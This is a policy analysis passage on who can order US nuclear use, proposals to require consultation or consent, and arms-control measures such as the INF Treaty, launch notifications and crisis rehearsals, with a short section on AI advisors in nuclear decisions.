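*The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) gives two former officials' conflicting accounts of the defense secretary's role in passing on an order. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon policy chief, told the Senate in 2017 that an order goes from the president through the secretary to Strategic Command. William Perry says it can go straight to the commanders and that the secretary has no authority to stop it. Even if McKeon is right, a secretary who held back a lawful order would be disobeying it.

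Members of the armed forces must refuse a clearly unlawful order. Under the law of armed conflict, an attack must serve a military purpose, distinguish soldiers from civilians, and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to its military value. Robert Kehler told the same Senate hearing that he would have declined to proceed with an illegal order. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said he did not know. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, reads the testimony as evidence that the military had no formal procedure for dealing with a president who insisted. Lawyers have also already reviewed the prepared strike plans, so an officer ordered to carry one out would have little reason to think the order illegal.

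In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) thought a president could "steamroll" the nuclear forces into carrying out even a catastrophic order. He could just as easily imagine the military pressuring a president into giving one. A duty to consult would help with a rash president, but it might make things worse for a pressured one if he had to consult the people pressuring him.

Officials have improvised checks before. In 1974, when advisers worried about President Richard Nixon's drinking and stability, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the Joint Chiefs to bring any emergency order from Nixon to him or Henry Kissinger first. Gronlund, Wright and Fetter (2018) point out in *How to limit presidential authority to order the use of nuclear weapons* that Schlesinger had no legal authority to intervene.

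The war with Iran revived the argument. In May 2026, Slovic and McDermott warned in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the president had psychological traits that could lead to an unwise nuclear order. A month earlier, a retired CIA officer had claimed that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who has no formal veto, had stopped Trump from using the nuclear codes. The White House called the claim false, and IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* reports that nothing corroborates it.

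### Two people to launch, one to decide

Armed forces often require two people to agree before anyone can take a step involving a nuclear weapon. According to Lewis and Tertrais, this "two-person rule" can mean that two officers must turn keys together, that a second official must verify an order, or that separate chains of command control the missiles and the warheads.

All of these safeguards make it harder for anyone to use a weapon without an order from the proper authority. In the United States that authority is the president, so the safeguards are satisfied once the crews know the order is his. Requiring a second official's consent at the top would be meant to stop a genuine order that is foolish or illegal, but it would also make it less certain that the forces would fire when they should. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this tension the "always/never" dilemma, because the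 weapons must always work when the right person orders their use and never otherwise.

Sole authority began partly as a safeguard. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Harry Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his explicit approval. Early Cold War officials expected generals to be readier than civilians to use the bomb, and Wellerstein thinks they were probably right, at least through the 1960s. He notes that no American statute sets a procedure for ordering nuclear use. A president could therefore create a duty to consult by directive, but a successor could cancel it the same way.

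### Who decides in other countries?

Wellerstein finds that practically every nuclear state seems to leave the decision to one leader. The evidence behind that impression varies a good deal.

| Country | Publicly known | Inferred or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | The president decides; the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff also have nuclear briefcases | Whether either of them must take part before an order can go out |
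| China | The Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, commands the nuclear forces | Top party leaders would probably decide together, but Xi may dominate them |
| Britain | Only the prime minister can authorise use; officers verify and send the order | Whether the head of the armed forces would refuse an irrational order |
| France | The president gives the order, and the chief of the defence staff has it carried out | Details of verification and succession |
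| India | A Political Council chaired by the prime minister is the only body that can authorise use | Whether the prime minister could act alone if the council could not meet |
| Pakistan | The National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister, includes ministers and military chiefs | The army would probably have the decisive voice |

In Britain, Charles Guthrie, a former head of the armed forces, told the BBC in 2008 that if a chief of the defence staff thought the prime minister had gone mad, he would make sure nobody obeyed an order to use nuclear weapons. No published rule supports his expectation. India's 1999 draft doctrine gave the power to authorise nuclear use to the prime minister or a designated successor, but the government's 2003 statement gave it to the Political Council.

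India and Pakistan have collective bodies for decisions about nuclear use, even though a missile could travel between them in about six minutes. This is workable because both have traditionally stored warheads apart from missiles, and a country that needs hours to assemble its weapons loses little by consulting first. The United States would have more trouble making time for a committee as long as it wants the option to launch on warning of an attack.

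### A declaration of war first

Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed the strictest American rule. Their *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* would bar the government from spending money on a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised such a strike. The restriction would end once the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs confirmed to the president that a nuclear strike had hit the United States or a listed ally.

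Both houses of Congress would have to act. On 8 December 1941, the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, they voted for war with Japan within about an hour of President Franklin Roosevelt's speech. A debate on starting a nuclear war would probably take longer, and Congress has not declared war since 1942. Members might also be away. Congress adjourned at the end of September 2026 until after the November elections, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, so members would have had to travel back to Washington for a vote during that recess. The bill has no fallback, so first use would stay forbidden if Congress could not meet.

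The bill also names no deputies for the two officials who must confirm an attack. Other laws let the deputy secretary and the vice chairman stand in for a superior who is dead or disabled, but it is less clear whether they could stand in for one who has not answered the phone for ten minutes.

Although Congress has already paid for the missiles, a ban on spending would still work through the officers who received the launch order, because they could cite the statute when they refused.

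The bill has little prospect of passing soon. In May 2026, the tracking site wtfvote.us still listed the House version as referred to two committees. *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*, a Common Dreams opinion article supporting the bill, counted 26 House co-sponsors and no hearings. The 2019 version had 82 House co-sponsors. If this Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

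### Certification by senior officials

Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, propose a faster check. Before a first strike, the defense secretary would certify that the order really came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Each could name someone to act in his place. The requirement would not apply during an enemy attack.

Betts and Waxman don't estimate how long their procedure would take. If both officials had deputies on duty, the validity check might take a minute or two, but a serious legal opinion on an unfamiliar target could take hours. Betts and Waxman expect the procedure to strengthen the president's control as well as limit it, because officers who doubted an order would know that the government's senior lawyer had approved it. The procedure would also help catch a false order from a hacker or an unstable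 aide.

A bill from Representative Scott Peters, *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*, contains a weaker version of this duty. The defense secretary would have to certify to five congressional leaders, no more than seven days before a first strike, that the president's decision was valid and legal. The seven-day limit restricts how old the certification can be but imposes no wait, so the secretary could send it a minute before the launch. The leaders would have no power to object. The bill names no one to certify in the secretary's place.

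### Consent from the line of succession

Gronlund and colleagues want two people besides the president to agree to any use of nuclear weapons, including retaliation. Normally these would be the vice president and the speaker of the House of Representatives, the next two in line for the presidency. The president would choose the strike, and either official could veto it if they judged the president unfit or the attack unlawful. The president cannot dismiss either one, and the speaker may belong to the opposing party.

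The Federal Emergency Management Agency already tracks everyone in the line of succession, so the Pentagon's command centre could call them quickly. If it could reach only one of them rather than two, one would be enough, and if it could reach nobody, the president could act alone.

In a missile attack, waiting for the extra consents would shorten the president's time to decide. Suppose the vice president and the speaker had heard the same briefing as the president and needed two minutes to answer after he chose a strike. He would then have to choose within five minutes instead of seven to launch the silo missiles before they were destroyed. The fallback for officials who cannot be reached does not cover one who is on the line but undecided.

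In the 1970s, the Federation of American Scientists proposed requiring a president to get majority approval from a committee of congressional leaders before using nuclear weapons first. A majority could still approve if a few members were absent, but gathering a committee takes longer than calling two people.

### Consulting allies

In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. British officials gave theirs on 4 July 1945, a month before the bombing of Hiroshima. Winston Churchill later wrote that whether to use the bomb had never been an issue. The requirement caused no delay because the Americans asked early, and it seems not to have affected the decision.

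NATO's rule is looser. Its members agreed in Athens in 1962 that the United States and Britain would consult their allies before using nuclear weapons if time and circumstances allowed. NATO now says that its Nuclear Planning Group must approve any nuclear mission by the alliance, and that the American president or the British prime minister must authorise the use of his country's weapons. The group includes every member except France and works by consensus, which could take hours or days. Using the American bombs in Europe would partly depend on allied pilots and aircraft, so a host government could also refuse to take part.

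A president can order an American submarine to fire on his own authority. His duty to consult allies lapses when time is short, and he decides whether it is. Allies therefore cannot block a response, but they also have no guarantee of being consulted.

### Which attacks would trigger the duty?

The definitions in the two bills matter more than their titles suggest. The table applies those definitions, and the rule that Gronlund and colleagues propose, to five situations.

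| Situation | Markey-Lieu bill | Peters bill | Successors' consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on North Korean launchers before any nuclear use | Congress must authorise it | Secretary must certify | Two must agree |
| Response to a nuclear strike on a NATO country | No restriction once confirmed | Exempt | Two must agree |
| Response to a nuclear strike on Ukraine | Congress must authorise it | Secretary must certify | Two must agree |
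| A conventional missile is heading for a NATO country | Congress must authorise it | Exempt | Two must agree |
| Sensors report missiles heading for the United States | Unclear | Exempt | Two must agree if reachable |

The Markey-Lieu restriction lifts when there "has been a nuclear strike", and lawyers could argue about whether missiles in flight count as one. Peters avoids this problem by exempting launch on warning, but defines that as the detection of any missile, nuclear or not, on course to hit the United States or a listed ally. In a conventional war in Europe, a single Russian missile headed for Poland would remove the check at a time when a president might be considering first use.

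Both bills would also stop applying once an enemy had used a nuclear weapon against an ally. The regional war that Chambers and colleagues consider most likely would begin this way, at least if the weapon landed on NATO territory. The president would have hours or days to consult, but neither bill would require it. Betts and Waxman's exemption for enemy attack is worded so briefly that their proposal might not require consultation in that case either.

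The rule would work better if it depended on how much time the president had rather than on who fired first. Officials would have to agree to any nuclear strike unless warning systems showed missiles about to hit the United States, or an attack had cut the president off from those officials. The rule would then cover the regional war without delaying a response in the minutes before impact.

### Could an enemy prevent retaliation?

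Whitlark (2019), in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, argues that requiring anyone else's consent to a nuclear launch would cause delay and make enemies doubt that the United States would respond. Wellerstein describes how an enemy might exploit such a rule by killing someone whose consent the president needed. He suggests that the rule could "degrade" to sole presidential authority under conditions set beforehand, so an enemy would gain little from the killing.

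Naming specific deputies also makes the plan harder to carry out. Suppose the command centre has a fixed time to find two officials and an equal, independent chance of reaching each person. The table compares a rule that requires two particular people with one that accepts any two of the first six in the line of succession.

| Chance of reaching each person | Two named people | Any two of six |
|---|---|---|
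| 50% | 25% | 89% |
| 70% | 49% | 98.9% |
| 90% | 81% | 99.99% |

The assumption of independence would fail in a strike on Washington, which might kill all six at once. Deputies would help in that case only if some were elsewhere, as one official already is during the State of the Union address.

If the duty to consult ended only when an official died, an enemy could block consent by jamming or cutting communications. The duty should therefore lapse if nobody answers within a set time. But a president who wanted to escape the check could then make sure that nobody answered. Gronlund and colleagues' arrangement partly guards against this, because the Pentagon's command centre, not the White House, would place the calls.

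An exemption or a fallback answers most of Whitlark's objection about retaliation, but not her worry about first use. The United States has long told its allies that it might use nuclear weapons first to defend them, and she doubts that any president could get Congress to authorise a launch, even with unlimited time. An enemy could exploit that difficulty, and an ally that noticed it might want its own nuclear weapons. Congress could authorise first use when it declared war, before the decision became urgent, but it might well refuse.

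Certification gives allies much less reason to worry, because two officials can answer within the hour. Whitlark still opposes it as a condition of launch. She would have the same officials discuss possible uses of force with Congress in peacetime, which would take no time in a crisis but would not stop anyone from ordering a launch. *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), a rebuttal to Betts and Waxman, defends the existing system on the ground that it has helped deter nuclear use for more than seventy years. Wellerstein is not persuaded by arguments based on a clean record, because nobody treats the absence of a nuclear war so far as a reason to stop studying how one might start.

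### Would advisers just say yes?

Gronlund and colleagues object that the president could fire a defense secretary or attorney general who refused, and keep firing replacements until one agreed. Nixon did something similar on 20 October 1973, when he ordered the firing of the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned rather than carry out the order, his deputy also refused and left, and the next official in line fired the prosecutor that evening.

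However, a president who had to remove two cabinet members before a first strike would lose some hours, and the officers waiting for the order would have a strong hint that something was wrong. Betts and Waxman count on the officers noticing, because their proposed law would give those officers firm legal grounds to refuse the order.

Requiring two officials to consent to a strike is a stronger check on rash orders if they judge independently. If each had an even chance of stopping a rash order, two independent officials would stop it 75% of the time, compared with 50% if they always thought alike. But independence would also block more justified strikes. If each official wrongly blocked 5% of them, two independent officials would block nearly 10%. That may be tolerable for first use, when the president can come back with a better case, but it would be a serious weakness in retaliation.

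### Could an AI advisor satisfy the duty?

The bills and proposals do not mention AI. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control in the Biden White House, imagines a system that recommends options to a president during a nuclear war, for example by identifying targets that other strikes have already destroyed. In its 2022 policy statement, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as carrying it out. Vaddi describes the later statement with China as much simpler.

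A law that requires the consent of the vice president or the attorney general plainly requires a person's consent. The word "designee" in Betts and Waxman's plan leaves a small loophole because it doesn't explicitly exclude a machine. A drafter could close it by specifying that the designee must be human.

It would be easier to comply with the duty without real consultation than to break it. An attorney general with ten minutes to judge a strike might ask a language model whether it was legal, read a confidently worded answer and sign. The legality of an attack depends on facts, such as whether a building is a barracks or a school, and the records behind the strike on Minab were wrong about that. If the defense secretary had used the same model, the second signature would not give the president an independent opinion.

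A rule requiring human advice first could prevent some of this. The terms below are analysis, not a published proposal. Officials in named posts, or their named human deputies, would give the president their own views before he saw an AI recommendation, so that the recommendation did not shape those views. Before they advised him, at least one of them would check the main factual claims with people or sensors independent of the AI system. Each would say which parts of the advice a model had written. The duty would lapse under the same conditions as any other consent requirement.

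If a president had six hours to decide, a duty to consult would mostly change the order of work, because staff would be tracing claims to their sources and hearing dissent anyway. If the president had only seven minutes, human advice would take up all the time the president could spare, so the duty would in effect exclude the AI advisor.

### What each rule would buy

These rules make a leader use more of the decision window before acting. None of them lengthens the window, so they are useful only when there is time to consult.

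| | Time gained | Situation | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of war | Probably a day or more before a strike | First use that Congress has not already authorised | No quick first strike; allies may doubt American protection; no fallback if Congress cannot meet |
| Certification by defense secretary and attorney general | Minutes to hours | First use | Little deterrence lost; the president can replace the officials |
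| Defense secretary's notice to Congress | Possibly only minutes | First use, with wide exemptions | Almost no deterrence lost, and almost no check gained |
| Consent of two successors | Minutes to hours; none in a missile attack, where it may cost the president two of his seven minutes | Any nuclear use, including a regional war | An undecided official could block retaliation |
| NATO consultation | Hours or days, if the president chooses to wait | A regional war in Europe | Possible leaks and visible disagreement |
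| Human advice before AI advice | Time for an independent check, if the window lasts hours | Any slow crisis in which a leader uses an AI advisor | Slower advice; needs an exemption for the last minutes |

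## Can treaties add delay or distance?

A duty to consult slows one government. Two governments can also agree in calmer times to wait before fighting, to keep fast missiles away from each other's territory, or to announce tests and exercises in advance. Such agreements add time before a crisis starts, so their value depends largely on whether they still hold once it has begun.

### A year before war

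In 1913 and 1914 William Jennings Bryan, the US secretary of state, signed about 30 treaties meant to delay wars, and roughly two-thirds took effect. Each treaty set up a permanent commission of five people. *Bryan Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that each government named one of its own citizens and one foreigner, and those four chose a fifth member from another country.

If diplomacy failed, the commission would investigate. In a treaty text published by the US State Department, both governments promise "not to declare war or begin hostilities" before the commission reports. The British treaty, kept by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1914), gave the commission a year to report unless both governments changed the limit. Afterwards, either government could still go to war.

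The treaties are not known to have delayed any war. The United States and Chile appear to have been the first to use a Bryan commission, in 1990, when they asked theirs to settle compensation for a 1976 car bombing in Washington. Italy had signed a treaty but declared war on the United States in December 1941 without an inquiry. Germany endorsed the idea but never signed. After a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* in May 1915, Bryan wanted to offer Germany an inquiry anyway, but President Woodrow Wilson refused, and Bryan resigned.

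The League of Nations, founded in 1920, applied a similar rule to all its members. Article 12 of its Covenant required them to submit any serious dispute to arbitration, a court or the League's Council, and they agreed "in no case to resort to war until three months after" the result. The Council had six months to report, so the delay could last nine months.

Individual cases are better evidence of whether members obeyed Article 12's duty to wait than a count of appeals to the article would be, because the duty applied automatically and governments usually appealed to the League under other articles. When Greek troops entered Bulgaria in October 1925, the Council told both countries to stop fighting and withdraw, and they did so within days. Both countries were small, and the great powers on the Council agreed with one another.

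Larger states found ways around the rule. Italy bombarded and occupied the Greek island of Corfu in 1923 and denied that this was war. Japan seized Manchuria from China in 1931 without declaring war. Ethiopia asked for a full Council inquiry into its dispute with Italy on 17 March 1935. If the Council had taken its full six months, the rule would have required Italy to wait until mid-December, but Italy invaded on 3 October. The Council found that Italy had broken Article 12, and League members imposed economic sanctions that left out oil. Italy conquered Ethiopia the following spring.

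A state that accepts a waiting period gives up the option of attacking early, which matters most if it expects to grow weaker by waiting. Germany was in that position in 1914. If it had signed a Bryan treaty with Russia, the Russian army could have mobilised legally during the inquiry, and the German plan to defeat France first would have become useless. Delay helped Italy in 1935, when it spent the months of diplomacy shipping troops to Africa.

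The Gondra Treaty, signed by American states in 1923, tried to close this gap by forbidding both war and mobilisation during an inquiry. An attack during the waiting period would have been obvious, but hidden preparations would have been harder to prove. The delay also lasted only as long as both sides preferred to wait. In a nuclear crisis, such a rule might hold back a country planning to strike first, but it could not sensibly bind one that had already been hit.

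### Removing the fastest missiles

Distance depends less on good faith during a crisis. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit Western European capitals from Soviet territory. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy American missiles in response while offering talks. The Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* listed 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in southern West Germany, with a range of 1,100 miles (about 1,770 kilometres), and 256 cruise missiles.

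George Shultz, who was US secretary of state at the time, told VOA in 2019 that such missiles took "only about 10 or 11 minutes" to arrive. The Pershing bases were about 2,000 kilometres from Moscow, slightly beyond the missile's stated range, but Soviet officials suspected that the missile could fly farther.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Inspectors watched the destruction. The Soviet Union eliminated the last of its 654 SS-20 missiles in May 1991, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019), a history of the agency that sent the American inspectors.

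The table's flight times for the Trident II, an American submarine missile, come from a computer model in Gronlund and Wright (1992), *Depressed Trajectory SLBMs*. The times for the Pershing and the Oreshnik, the missile Russia fired at Dnipro in 2024, come from the method used earlier for India and Pakistan, adjusted for the curve of the Earth. That method gives 11.2 minutes for a Trident flight, compared with 12.5 in the computer model, so the real Pershing and Oreshnik times are probably a minute or more longer than the table shows.

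| Missile and path | Distance (km) | Flight time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Trident II, fully loaded, at full range | 7,400 | 29 |
| Trident II from nearer the coast, usual path | 1,850 | 12.5 |
| Trident II from nearer the coast, low path | 1,850 | about 7 |
| Pershing II at its stated range | 1,770 | 11 |
| Oreshnik, eastern Belarus to Berlin | 1,230 | 9 |
| Oreshnik, just east of the Ural mountains to Berlin | 3,010 | 15 |
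| Tomahawk cruise missile at 880 km/h | 2,000 | about 136 |

A Soviet leader facing only long-range missiles would have had up to 18 minutes more warning than one facing Pershings. But American submarines could still come close. Cartwright and Dvorkin estimated 10 minutes for a missile launched from the Norwegian Sea, so the treaty did not lengthen the shortest possible warning. Moscow benefited mainly because the treaty removed a missile accurate enough to destroy buried command posts, which submarine missiles of the early 1980s could not reliably do.

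Cruise missiles belonged in the ban for a different reason. They take hours to arrive, but because they fly low, radar may detect them late, so a leader may have much less time to decide than the full flight time.

The United States gave up fast strikes on Soviet command posts, and the Soviet Union gave up a way of hitting European ports and airfields without using its long-range missiles. Some Western critics feared that removing the Pershings would make an American nuclear defence of Europe less believable. The ban also covered conventional missiles, which later put the United States at a disadvantage in Asia because China had not signed.

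Routine inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, and later said the tests had begun in 2008. By the American account, Russia tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some weapons, and at short range from a mobile one. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) notes that the State Department's annual finding gave no details of the missile's capabilities. Russia denied the charge. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice of its withdrawal.

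As long as both countries obeyed the ban, the decision time it added would have lasted through a crisis of a few weeks. The Pentagon tested a ground-launched Tomahawk 16 days after the treaty ended, but the US Army did not receive its first launchers until late 2022.

### Deployments since 2019

In April 2024 the United States sent a Typhon launcher, which can fire Tomahawks, to the Philippines for an exercise and left it there. That July the American and German governments announced that they planned a larger deployment in Germany. The Irish Times' *US move on long-range missiles creates problems for Europe* (2026) lists Tomahawks, SM-6 missiles and the hypersonic Dark Eagle among the weapons due to arrive in 2026.

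The Pentagon cancelled the deployment in May 2026, a defence official confirmed (Slayton, 2026, *Pentagon cancels planned deployment of long-range missile unit to Germany*). Earlier that month, German officials had said there was no "definitive cancellation" (The Straits Times, *German defence ministry says no 'definitive cancellation' of US weapons deployment*). Germany also hoped to buy Typhon launchers, but that was reportedly not working out either (Höller, 2026, *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown*). Most of Europe's own long-range missiles are due from 2027 (YAC News, 2026, *NATO plans deep strikes on Russian bases and factories if attacked*).

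*惊人的反转！美国被曝因担忧俄方反应，将取消美德重要合作* (2026), a Chinese-language ifeng article, summarises Politico's June report that Washington was withholding Tomahawks from Germany partly because officials feared Russia would treat their deployment as an escalation and retaliate. The article adds that the war with Iran had used up many of the missiles. If fear of escalation was a reason, Washington showed the restraint a treaty would have required without getting any from Moscow in return.

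Russia had promised not to deploy such missiles first, but dropped the promise in August 2025. Belarus announced in December that an Oreshnik system had arrived. Lewis and two colleagues found the likely site, a disused airfield five kilometres from the Russian border (Lewis 2025, *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*). Satellite images showed crews clearing a lumber mill in August and rebuilding the railhead, a feature of Russian strategic missile bases but not usually of army ones.

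Commercial satellites can therefore reveal a new base within months, but they are less useful for counting weapons. Centrum.cz's *Zelenskyj varuje* reports that the site looks big enough for two or three launchers, but that nobody has publicly confirmed how many launchers are there or whether the site has complete missiles. *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat to Kyiv* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence chief said in September 2026 that units of the Oreshnik brigade were in Belarus.

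Moving the Oreshnik to Belarus hardly changes anyone's decision window, because moving the launcher five kilometres back into Russia would add about a second to the missile's flight. Centrum.cz considers the deployment political for this reason. Inquisitr's *Putin Pushes Nuclear Missiles to Europe’s Edge* repeats an unsourced estimate that the missile could reach Britain from Belarus in eight minutes. The method used for the table gives about 12 minutes to London on an ordinary path, so eight would require a much flatter one.

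Withdrawing the missiles behind the Urals would give Berlin about six more minutes to decide. But the launchers are mobile, and Russia could bring them back by rail within days, probably when their return would cause the most alarm. Destroying the missiles, as the INF Treaty required, makes the extra time last much longer.

### Submarines and low trajectories

The INF Treaty did not cover submarine-launched missiles. One proposal is to keep missile submarines a minimum distance from the other side's coast. If they had to stay at least 4,000 kilometres from Washington, a missile on an ordinary path would take about 19 minutes to arrive, instead of 12.5 from 1,850 kilometres. Warning, briefing, sending the order and firing take 15 minutes, so a president who wanted to launch the silo missiles would have about four minutes to decide, where he now has none.

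The gain would disappear early in a crisis. A submarine at 20 knots could cover the extra 2,150 kilometres in about two and a half days. The other side might not notice, because missile submarines are built to avoid detection, and a navy that found one inside the zone might not say so, to avoid revealing how well it could track submarines. A keep-out zone would also shrink the area in which submarines can hide. The United States could give up some of that area, since a Trident II with half its heavy warheads can fly about 11,000 kilometres, but a smaller force or one with shorter-range missiles might become easier to destroy.

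Limits on missile tests look more promising. A missile with fuel to spare can fly a depressed trajectory, a low path that reaches its target sooner. A Trident II fired at a target 1,850 kilometres away normally climbs to 450 kilometres and takes 12.5 minutes. Gronlund and Wright calculate that a path peaking at 120 kilometres would take 7.2 minutes. When they wrote, experts thought that bombers on alert needed 7 to 10 minutes to escape after a submarine launch and that the United States needed about 10 minutes to fire its silo missiles, even if nobody spent any time deciding.

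The faster path is much less accurate. In the model, the warheads' scatter along the line of flight grows from about 130 metres at full range to between 1.3 and 2.4 kilometres, which is accurate enough to destroy parked bombers but not missile silos. Attacking silos this way would require warheads that can manoeuvre to correct their course.

Gronlund and Wright therefore propose limiting how low a missile may fly in tests, and banning faster boosters and manoeuvring warheads. Neither side would lose much deterrence, because retaliation does not need to arrive five minutes sooner. However, low paths can also help missiles get past defences. Even in the Cold War, the CIA judged in *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) that Soviet submarines were unlikely to use such paths.

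Radars can track a test flight, so a violation would be hard to hide. A commander could still try an untested flight path in a war, but would have less reason to trust it and could not run a proper test programme during a crisis. But technology has weakened the proposal since 1992. Russia now deploys manoeuvring hypersonic gliders and the United States is developing its own, so a new agreement would have to cover weapons that both governments have spent heavily to acquire.

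### Notice of tests and exercises

The least demanding agreements require only advance notice. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range land-based or submarine-launched missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. In 1989 they also agreed to give 14 days' notice of one major heavy-bomber exercise each year. Neither government has announced that it is leaving either agreement, although the notifications required by New START ended with that treaty.

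The 1988 agreement does not cover intermediate-range missiles, so it did not require even the 30 minutes' notice that Russia gave before firing the Oreshnik.

India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give three days' notice of ballistic missile tests, but not of cruise missile tests. Under a 1991 agreement, they also announce large exercises 15 to 60 days ahead. More than 140 countries have joined the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement from 2002 that includes notice of ballistic missile and space launches, but China and Pakistan have not.

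In Europe, the Vienna Document calls for governments to give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops. It exempts exercises that the troops aren't told about in advance, and Russia has used that exemption repeatedly. In February 2022, Ukraine and the Baltic states used the document to demand explanations of Russian troop movements. Russia gave no satisfactory answer and invaded Ukraine later that month. Russia stopped sharing its annual military data in 2023, so the document now has little effect on the country for which it is most needed.

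Notice of missile tests has held up better. In April 2022, two months into its invasion of Ukraine, Russia notified the United States before testing its new Sarmat missile. Both governments wanted to avoid a nuclear false alarm even while they opposed each other over the war, whereas notice of troop movements would have reduced Russia's element of surprise.

A government that gives notice of missile launches and troop movements loses the chance to test its forces' readiness without a rival watching. Satellites would detect an unannounced missile launch in about a minute and a large troop movement within days. Failure to give notice is a warning, but it could mean either an attack or an official's carelessness.

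### Time gained and options given up

Of these agreements, a verified ban that destroys missiles has the most lasting effect on decision time, but it adds few minutes unless it also deals with submarines. None of them would help much in the regional war that Chambers and colleagues consider most likely, because the fighting would already have started.

| | Time gained | Situation | Does it last in a crisis? | Price |
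|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period before war | Nine months to a year | A dispute that neither side is determined to fight over | Only while both sides prefer to wait | No early attack; a rival can arm in the meantime |
| Ban on intermediate-range missiles | Up to 18 minutes; none if submarines are close | A missile attack on Moscow or a European capital | Yes, unless someone has cheated beforehand | No fast regional strikes, even conventional ones |
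| Missiles withdrawn behind the Urals | About 6 minutes for Berlin | The same | For days | Little for Russia, which could return them |
| Submarine keep-out zone | 6 or 7 minutes | An attack from the sea | For two or three days | Less room for submarines to hide |
| Limit on low-trajectory tests | About 5 minutes | A surprise attack on bombers or command posts | Mostly | Little deterrence; one way past missile defences |
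| Notice of launches and exercises | Prevents some short windows; days or weeks to ask questions | Tests and manoeuvres that look like an attack | Partly | No secret readiness tests; a false notice could hide an attack |

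## What can be done when the window cannot be lengthened?

Treaties can add a few minutes to a missile's journey, but a leader may still have only seven minutes to decide, or a few hours in a regional war. Governments can try to help leaders use that time better. Chambers and colleagues conclude that better-prepared advisers and better procedures would bring "the most benefit at the lowest cost" of the measures they studied. This ranking is a judgment, because they did not measure how many minutes either would save.

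In an invented example, a president has seven minutes to decide. He spends two waiting for advisers to join the call, two working out what the officers want from him and two hearing the options, which leaves one minute for questions. If rehearsal and better communication links cut the first two steps to half a minute each, he would have four of the seven minutes for questions.

### A handbook for a nuclear crisis

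Chambers and colleagues propose a "nuclear crisis compendium", a handbook that officials would open at the start of a conflict with a nuclear-armed state. For each such state, it would describe its weapons, how its leaders might use them and how the fighting could escalate. It would also list the decisions a president might face, the information needed for each, and the steps for consulting advisers and allies. Each new administration could revise the handbook to suit its president and record which kinds of response he would probably rule out.

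The handbook would save the most time in the regional war that the study describes as most likely. Strategic Command has strike plans ready, but the regional commands that would fight the war have had little practice planning for nuclear weapons. After a first nuclear strike, the president would want to know the damage, the state of both sides' forces, the enemy's motive and the allies' reaction. Officials who had agreed on that list beforehand could start collecting answers at once.

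The White House did something similar before Russia invaded Ukraine. In late 2021, after intelligence agencies reported Russian preparations, a team at the National Security Council wrote a playbook of responses for the first two weeks of an invasion. The team ran through the scenarios in tabletop exercises, including one with cabinet members. Western governments announced heavy sanctions within days of the attack, though they also had months of warning.

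A handbook can also preserve a mistake. American officials writing one in September 1962 would probably have stated that Moscow was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Each assumption should therefore carry a date and the name of an office that can confirm it.

### Rehearsing with the people who would decide

Officers who work on nuclear weapons full time practise constantly, but Chambers and colleagues found that most of the senior officials who would advise a president have had "minimal exposure" to the process. Briefings for a new administration usually cover the weapons and the procedures but not how to decide in a crisis. The study recommends putting the main advisers through a tabletop exercise or war game every year.

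Presidents have taken part in exercises before. In March 1982 Ronald Reagan watched part of one called Ivy League, in which William Rogers, a former secretary of state, played the president. Thomas Reed, an aide who was there, recalled Reagan's shock as red dots marking Soviet nuclear explosions spread across a map of the United States. Chambers and colleagues also suggest having a former politician or a confidant stand in when the president cannot attend.

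A single exercise may teach the wrong lesson. In his 2020 book *The Bomb*, the journalist Fred Kaplan describes how two groups of Obama administration officials played through a Russian nuclear strike during a war in the Baltic region. The deputies chose a conventional response, but their cabinet-level bosses chose to fire nuclear weapons at Belarus. An official who took part in only one of those sessions could have concluded that the answer was obvious. Chambers and colleagues warn that someone who has done only one exercise may rely on it too heavily in a real crisis.

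They also expect officials to worry that news of a poor performance could leak, embarrassing them and weakening deterrence.

### Plainer briefings and links that hold

By 2019, the military had already made its conference calls easier to follow by using more conversational scripts, and the aides who accompany the president had more training in guiding him through the process. Chambers and colleagues want the briefings to put the threat in context and explain the benefits and risks of each option in language an elected politician would use. They also say the procedure should not press a president to decide or encourage him to use nuclear weapons.

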